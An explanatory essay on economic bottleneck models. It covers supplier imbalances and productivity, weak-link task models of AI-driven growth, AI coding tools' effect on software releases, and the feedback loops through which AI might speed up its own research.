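Most industries depend on suppliers much as an application depends on its model. A carmaker buys software, sensors, batteries and tyres from industries that improve at very different rates, and better software alone won't give an electric car a longer range. Economists have used this dependence to explain why American productivity has grown slowly since the 1970s despite rapid progress in computing, and to forecast how much AI could speed up growth.

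### Industries with uneven suppliers

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, asked whether an industry improves more slowly when its suppliers advance unevenly. They measured improvement by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of an industry's output that its labour, capital, energy and materials don't account for. In their model, an industry innovates more often when its inputs are more advanced:

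rate of innovation = H(Σ αⱼ · h(Aⱼ))

Aⱼ is the technology of supplier j, αⱼ is that supplier's weight in the industry's costs, and H and h are increasing functions. The effect of uneven progress depends on the shape of h. If h flattens as technology improves, the gain from one supplier pulling ahead is smaller than the loss from another falling behind, so unevenness slows innovation even when the suppliers' average technology stays the same. If h gets steeper, the most advanced suppliers matter most, and unevenness speeds up innovation.

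This applies only to innovation. For ordinary production, the model uses a weighted product (σ = 1). An industry with one backward supplier can therefore keep producing but has trouble developing anything new.

To estimate the effect, Acemoglu and colleagues used an approximation:

TFP growth = β₁ · (average growth of suppliers) + β₂ · (variance of suppliers' growth) + other factors

The variance is the suppliers' average squared distance from their mean, weighted by how much the industry buys from each. The main data cover 462 American manufacturing industries over six five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. In the baseline regression, β₁ is 0.81 and β₂ is −0.74, with a standard error of 0.12.

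Suppose an industry buys equal amounts from two suppliers. If both grow 10% in five years, the variance of their growth rates is zero. If one grows 20% and the other doesn't grow at all, the average is still 10%, but the variance is 0.01 and the industry's growth is 0.74 percentage points lower. That is a large difference, since total factor productivity (TFP) in the average industry grew by only 1.8% in five years. In the preferred estimate, doubling the variance among an industry's suppliers is associated with about 0.9 percentage points less growth.

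If one supplier speeds up from 10% to 20% while the other stays at 10%, the higher average adds about 4 percentage points to the industry's growth and the higher variance subtracts about 0.2. On these estimates, lagging suppliers reduce the benefit of fast ones but don't cap it.

The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled between the mid-1970s and the 2000s, largely because TFP grew so much faster in computers and electronics than in the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance among each industry's suppliers had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, manufacturing TFP would have grown 6.5% instead of 3.3% in the decade to 2007. Both figures are presumably averages per five-year period, like the rest of the data. Growth of 6.5% would have been close to that of the two previous decades.

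The industries that held others back most between 1997 and 2007 included pharmaceutical preparation, organic chemicals, printed circuit assembly and turbine generators. Makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves were among those that suffered most from uneven progress across their suppliers.

### Whether the imbalance is the cause

A single event, such as a jump in energy prices, can hit an industry and its suppliers at once, which could produce these correlations even if neither affects the other. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate using only the part of American suppliers' growth that they could predict from the same industries in France, Germany and Britain. For all industries together, β₂ was −0.90, compared with −0.88 in the ordinary regression, although the standard error rose from 0.16 to 0.39. This check removes shocks that affected only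 the United States, but not worldwide shocks, which would appear in the European data too.

They also checked whether an industry's growth was linked to the future variance of its suppliers, as a hidden long-run trend might cause, and found no such link in the manufacturing data.

Patents provide evidence that doesn't depend on measuring productivity. Technology fields produce fewer patents when the fields they cite advance unevenly, and so do individual firms. These patterns make it less likely that the main result merely reflects industries buying less of an input that has become relatively expensive.

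The most serious criticism concerns the productivity data. In *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, Fernald and Piga (2023) point out that the dataset looks very different from others, so it doesn't help explain the well-known changes in American productivity growth, which slowed in the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. Correcting one anomaly strengthened the result. But when they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industry groups, uneven progress among suppliers seemed, if anything, to be good for growth.

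Broad groups can hide an imbalance, because a group with both a fast industry and a slow one has a moderate average. That could explain why the effect would disappear in the second dataset, but it is harder to see why it would reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the size of their effect as "suggestive but far from definitive". Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes them as expecting a rapid takeoff in productivity if the lagging industries catch up, a forecast they call "perhaps even rash".

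Slow adoption by firms could also explain the weak productivity growth. Acemoglu and colleagues recount the economic historian Paul David's 1990 argument that electrification raised the productivity of American industry only after considerable delays. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson expect something similar with AI, because firms first have to invest in new skills and ways of working. This kind of delay ends once firms have learned to use the technology, whereas an imbalance between suppliers lasts until the slow ones improve, however well firms use the fast ones. In the first years after a breakthrough, the statistics would look much the same in either case.

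### Unlimited software in a finite economy

Economists who forecast AI's effects usually divide the economy into tasks instead of industries. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, output comes from many complementary tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links because the scarcest ones limit the economy's total output.

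When σ is 0.5, the formula adds the inverses of the tasks' outputs, as it did for two layers. A task with unlimited output adds zero to the sum, but the remaining tasks still keep total output finite.

The same arithmetic gives the value of unlimited software. In a competitive economy with σ at 0.5, the share of income that goes to a task equals its share of that sum. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Making it unlimited removes 2% of the sum and leaves 98%, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. For other values of σ, the formula is

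new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of income. Jones and Tonetti also apply it to all cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of GDP:

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

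These gains assume that the output of every other task stays the same, which is a strong assumption for cognitive work. The people who earn half of all labour income would be doing work that machines could now do for free, and many of them would look for other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%, which is still small for an economy with unlimited cognitive work.

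The conclusion therefore depends mostly on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Most of these studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value for individual tasks should be lower, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. The history of computers also suggests that σ is low. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

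### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to work out how much automation had contributed to past growth. By one definition it contributed nothing, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine once the two cost the same, and so saves no money on the day of the switch. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. If the task costs $100 a day at the switch and the machine improves 3.6% a year, the task will cost about $70 a day after ten years, while a worker who didn't improve would still cost $100.

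In the accounting, TFP growth is the sum of a baseline and this gain:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead over workers)

The baseline includes improvements in workers and all other sources of productivity growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate it at no more than −0.1% a year. Capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improved at theirs. Multiplying that gap by capital's share and adding the baseline gives 1.2% a year, the actual rate of productivity growth.

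If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Those machines would have become so cheap that they accounted for almost none of the economy's income, so further improvements to them would have added little to growth.

The accounting relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti had it list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, machines' minimum lead over workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which would leave little of the result. The reported minimum lead across sectors also fell between versions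 of the paper, from 5 percentage points in the February abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), to 3 in the March version.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of the economy's output funds new ideas, which improve machines faster than they improve workers. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more ideas. Economic growth therefore speeds up, but the tasks people still do slow this acceleration.

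They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
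| Economic growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

Infinite income is of course impossible. In practice, it means that growth gets faster and faster until something outside the model stops it.

The two cases differ in how strongly output and ideas feed back into each other, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in one number. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. The number is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, growth in the private business case would eventually settle at about 19% a year, but only after well over a century. Slightly different data could put the number above 1, so the model is a poor guide to the distant future of that case. Its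 forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to such changes.

Even the fast case depends on machines eventually taking over almost all tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. This is a strict cap, though it can arrive after a long boom. In their example with 5% of tasks left to people, unlimited productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. For private business, simulations with and without such permanently human tasks are nearly identical for 75 years, so observers could not tell from growth figures whether a cap was coming.

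### How fast machines could take over the remaining tasks

The main objections to this forecast concern the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be worth most. The model's numbers come from decades of data that mostly predate today's AI, and Coey doubts they still apply. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI and who could relieve the shortage of human labour.

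Digital workers would change the model less than it might seem, because it already counts any machine that does a task as capital. They would matter if they could do tasks no machine can do yet, which again means faster automation. Directed research is a stronger objection. As machines take over other work, the remaining human tasks make up a growing share of the economy's costs, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. But a high reward doesn't guarantee a solution, and these tasks may be the last ones left because they are the hardest to automate. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modeling them.

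The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts most of the model but disputes the timing. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that σ for human tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. He still expects other limits after 2030, such as energy.

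That would be a sharp break with the past. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Firms have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and at that rate the human share would halve in about 40 years. For it to fall to 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year.

The blogger's main evidence is METR's measurements of task length, which he believes will carry over to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly programming and research, and a robot also has to be built, sold and maintained. He may well be right that the remaining problems in robotics are fairly ordinary engineering, but that would not make 2030 realistic. Jones and Tonetti's slow case, on the other hand, may be too slow, because it assumes that AI will automate work no faster than earlier machines did. The simulation based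 on the computer industry allows for faster automation than in the past, and its growth of nearly 10% by 2040 is already far above historical rates.

### More code and a few more releases

Software development has adopted AI faster than almost any other kind of work, so it offers an early test of the weak-link idea. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

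The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a whole task on their own. On average, developers who had adopted all three produced:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
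| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The pattern was the same for each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone, for example, increased lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of production stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with new effort, such as checking the code or deciding what to include. They estimate σ at 0.25 for this combination. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The gain shrinks again at every later stage. A tool that speeds up a late stage therefore increases releases more than an equally good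 tool for writing code.

The increase in releases may not have reached users at all. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though by very different amounts. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps has almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them.

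The measured decline from stage to stage may have causes other than a bottleneck in human effort. AI tools may write longer code for the same function, which would inflate the first row of the table. Developers may also use them for experiments they never intended to release, and large projects started with the newest agents may not have reached release yet. The estimate of σ isn't independent evidence of a bottleneck, because it comes from the same decline and assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before.

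The comparison isn't a randomised experiment either. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete increased commits by about 40%, while the estimated productivity gain in earlier field experiments was about 26%. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Still, an overestimate of the effect on coding wouldn't by itself explain why the gains shrink so much between coding and release.

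### When the slow step comes last

Chips come before training, so a shortage of chips stops training runs from starting. In software, the slow step is review, which comes after coding, so AI tools can keep writing code at full speed while unreviewed code piles up. Coding activity can keep rising long after releases have levelled off, so a forecaster has to measure progress by the output at the end of the chain.

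Because the steps happen in order, the fast one can also do harm. People have to spend time on AI-written code before they can reject it, and Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are getting more poor AI-driven submissions, which use up their core developers' time. The constant-elasticity formula does not include this effect, because in it more of one input never lowers output.

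Suppose a code reviewer has 40 hours a week and needs an hour for each submission. At first she receives 40 a week, half of them good, and accepts 20. With AI tools, contributors send in 120, but only a quarter are good. The number of good submissions has risen from 20 to 30, but she still has time to review only 40. If she can't tell in advance which ones are good, she will accept about 10, and the project's output will fall by half.

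More code would only lengthen her queue. If a tool cut the time per review to half an hour, she would be back at 20 accepted submissions a week. If contributors' tools also made half of the submissions good again, she would accept 40. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI increases final output most when it produces work that needs less checking or takes over the later stages. The autonomous agents already submit complete pull requests, but someone still has to review them before they become part of the product.

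## AI that speeds up AI research

A slow layer caps the others only while it stays slow. AI coding tools create a backlog of unreviewed code because people still do the reviewing, and the backlog would shrink if AI did that too. Better AI systems could similarly speed up the layers beneath them by helping researchers find better algorithms, engineers design better chips and manufacturers produce more of those chips. All three would lead to still better AI systems, so the layers would form feedback loops.

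Cunningham and colleagues worked out when such loops produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which algorithms improve by a rising percentage each year even if a laboratory gets no additional people or chips. In their models, automation alone doesn't guarantee this, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would certainly set off an intelligence explosion.

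### Elasticities along a loop

The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up algorithm research by 0.8%. A 1% improvement in algorithms then speeds up algorithm research by 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4%. The elasticities multiply because the second applies only to the 0.5% rise in capabilities, so the loop has no effect if either elasticity is zero.

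Existing algorithms also affect research directly. They give researchers something to build on, but they also use up the easiest ideas. Suppose this direct effect is 0.5, so that 1% better algorithms raise the pace of new improvements by 0.5%. Both effects occur at once, so they add up to 0.9. The general condition for acceleration is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

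The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage of the current level. In the example, the algorithms are 1% better but the monthly improvement is only 0.9% larger, so the improvement is a slightly smaller percentage of the current level. Each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If research responded to capabilities with an elasticity of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last. If the total were exactly one, growth would stay exponential.

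In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below one, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of AI algorithms have found the same. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from the loop through AI capabilities.

The elasticities have to fall at some point, because growth would become infinite if their total stayed above one. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could weaken the loop, including shortages of good data, of chips to run experiments or the AI researchers, and of people to do the work the AI researchers can't.

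### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training consists of two necessary processes, with compute costs that add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both start at 1 and AI improves only the second:

| Efficiency of the second process | Overall efficiency compared with the start | Overall gain from another 1% in the second process |
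|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 times | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 52 | 1.96 times | 0.02% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 times | None |

The last column is one of the links in the loop, and it weakens as the second process improves. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the other links multiply to 3. The total for the second process starts at 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2, so its progress accelerates, and keeps accelerating until the process is five times as efficient as it was at the start. Overall progress stops accelerating much sooner, when the second process is about 1.7 times as efficient as it was at the start and training as a whole is 1.25 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

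A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even perfect optimization could only double its speed.

Spurts of progress seem most likely where a computer can check results quickly, for example when AI makes an existing model run faster. Finding out whether a new model design is better takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that AI will speed up work on algorithms, mathematics and software well before most other work. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the capabilities that most of the economy needs improve at an ordinary pace.

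### Amdahl's law and the laboratories' own figures

The same arithmetic applies to research time. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to show how little a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If work that took half the original time becomes 52 times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/52), or 1.96, times as fast. Doubling the speed-up of that half to 104 times raises the overall speed-up only to 1.98 times. Extending the 52-fold speed-up to work that took 90% of the original time would raise the overall speed-up to 8.5 times.

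In June 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 52 times on one training-code task. In September it reported no sustained doubling of its overall progress. The two reports are compatible if such tasks make up about half of AI research or less, though the one-half share is only an illustration. Both reports are Anthropic's accounts of its own work.

Other figures show a similar pattern, with smaller gains for broader measures:

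| What the figure covers | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| One training-code task at Anthropic | About 52 times |
| Code that Anthropic's engineers ship per quarter | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic's overall progress | No sustained doubling |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares recent output with the average for 2021 to 2025. Cunningham and colleagues took the two productivity estimates from an Anthropic system card and a METR survey, and they think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. The rows have different starting dates and partly cover different people, so only their rough order is informative. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is also near the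 low end.

Amdahl's law assumes p is constant, but AI keeps taking over new parts of research. Deciding what to try next may be one of the hardest parts to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If that carries over to everyday research, AI is starting to help with some of the work that has held back overall progress.

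### Fifteen per cent per unit of capability

To estimate how close the software loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged their condition into three factors that researchers can try to measure:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
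2. The second factor is how much better algorithms raise capabilities, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points.
3. The third is how much each additional point raises research productivity. This factor is almost unknown.

For their product to exceed one, each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

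The evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has risen by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet but seems to be getting stronger.

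The comparison is fragile. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Required gain per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The fourfold gain came entirely in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |
| Productivity rose 1.4 to 2 times instead of 4 times | 15% | 2 to 4% |
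| The fourfold gain applies to only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The second row uses a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that covers all stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues think recent models have probably helped researchers much more than earlier ones did, and the third row is an extreme case of this. The last row counts only researchers' one-third share of development costs, since a more productive engineer doesn't replace the chips that research also uses.

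Two of these changes would put the loop above the threshold, and two would put it much further below. Laboratories publish almost nothing about how much they spend on AI labour for research, so machines like those I. J. Good described could be running laboratories before anyone establishes whether the loop is above the threshold. Spending on AI labour also affects the first factor. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year because laboratories run more AI researchers, the return to research is lower and the required gain is higher.

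In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. But he was forecasting automation, which may not lead to acceleration.

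### Slower loops through chips and money

The software loop runs on existing chips, but AI can also improve the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought ordered three loops by speed in 2025:

| Loop | What AI improves | What each round has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip design | Performance of each chip | A new chip generation, about every two years |
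| Chip production | Number of chips | New fabs, which take three to five years to build and ramp up |

Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. This loop already works for a single firm, because a developer with better models can sell more and raise more capital. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. The evidence for the loop across the whole economy is much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

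Loops that run through several layers can reinforce each other, so testing each layer separately may miss an acceleration. Take a hypothetical case with two layers:

| | If software is 1% better | If there are 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress rises by | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Pace of chip production rises by | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Neither layer can keep accelerating alone, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both below one. But suppose software improves by 1% and the number of chips grows by 0.46%. The pace of software progress then rises by 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.46, or 1.03%, and the pace of chip production rises by 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.46, or about 0.48%. In both layers, the pace rises about 1.03 times as much as the level, so together they accelerate.

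The table's largest eigenvalue is 1.03, which is the factor by which the table multiplies a mix of improvements whose proportions stay the same. The acceleration sustains itself when this eigenvalue exceeds one. With two layers, we can check this without calculating the eigenvalue. The layers' effects on themselves fall short of one by 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08. Their effects on each other are 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.10. The two layers accelerate because 0.10 is larger than 0.08. If better software helped chip production only half as much, the 0.10 would drop to 0.05, which is less than 0.08, and growth would slow down.

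In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger network of this kind, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In their simulation, growth became infinite within six years when AI automated all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Six years would leave time for only one or two rounds of fab construction, though.

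### Whether growth accelerates and when

The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates, but it doesn't include build times, so a loop that takes a week can have the same strength as one that takes five years.

Suppose something permanently raises research effort by 1%. Through the software loop, every 1% of extra effort adds another 0.8% after one month. Through chip production, it adds a further 0.4% after three years. With the software loop alone, the extra effort would rise to almost 5% within a year and level off at 5%, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the software loop took less than a month, the extra effort would approach 5% sooner but would still level off there.

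With both loops, the strengths add up to 1.2, so the extra effort eventually grows without limit. For the first three years, though, nobody would notice the difference. The extra effort would still level off at about 5%, and observers might conclude that the acceleration had failed. After that, the long-run pace would depend mostly on chips:

| Time per software round | Time per chip round | Time for the extra effort to double in the long run |
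|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 years | 40 months |
| 1 week | 3 years | 37 months |
| 1 month | 1 year | 16 months |

Running the software loop four times as fast shortens the doubling time by three months, while cutting the chip round to a year shortens it by 24 months. The slow layer therefore determines the timing of growth in this example, but it doesn't cap growth, which keeps accelerating. If the software loop had a strength of 1.2 by itself, the extra effort would double about every four months, and chips would hardly affect the timing at first.

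Much therefore depends on whether AI can shorten the slow rounds, and some of the obstacles are not technical. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### More AI researchers and more research tasks

Even the software loop has a fast part and a slow part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways better AI helps research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, so raising efficiency is like adding AI researchers.

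Simpler models combine the number of researchers with their ability, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In the model, the number of people and chips stays fixed, and research tasks are complements. Research effort then has two upper limits:

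effort ≤ L + X

effort ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the number of researchers whose work the AI systems could do, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The first limit depends on efficiency. If L is 1,000 and X is 3,000, a laboratory can't do more than 4,000 people's work, however high α is, because automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

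The second limit depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, and it applies even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0, research effort can at most double, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times with half of the tasks automated and about 370 times with 90% automated. The tasks left to people still limit research effort, but the limit rises steeply as AI takes over more of them.

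In the long run, the limit that rises more slowly sets the pace. An acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both limits. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling multiplies the first limit, efficiency, by about 2.1, which is barely enough, and the second by about 11. The efficiency estimate comes from dividing the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor, about 2.5, by the logarithm of research staff's, about 2.4, which gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research.

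Capability is harder to measure because no public list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and used its own models to rate how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. It reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Tadepalli instead combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's collection. If AI can do every task up to its time horizon, and long tasks get rarer at a steady rate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. After three doublings, people would do less than 7% of the work they do now. Only part of this counts towards the software loop, because more than half of the growth in time horizons came from additional training compute. This gives a return for capability of 3.45.

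That figure rests on little data. The estimate of how quickly long tasks get rarer uses only 15 tasks of more than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4. If σ is 0 instead, the return falls to about 1.3. With both changes, it would be about 0.5, and capability would become the bottleneck.

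Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs:

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't a probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, holding in 80% of the combinations. The rate of efficiency progress is also by far the largest source of uncertainty. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year, and the lowest counts only the algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale.

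Trammell's model limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based on ratios of past growth rates, including both of these calibrations. In his model, a return below one still rules out an explosion, but a return above one is no longer enough to predict one.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. By one published measure that includes it, research inputs grow about 3.2 times a year instead of 2.4. With that figure, the return for efficiency drops from 1.07 to 0.80, and the software loop no longer sustains itself.
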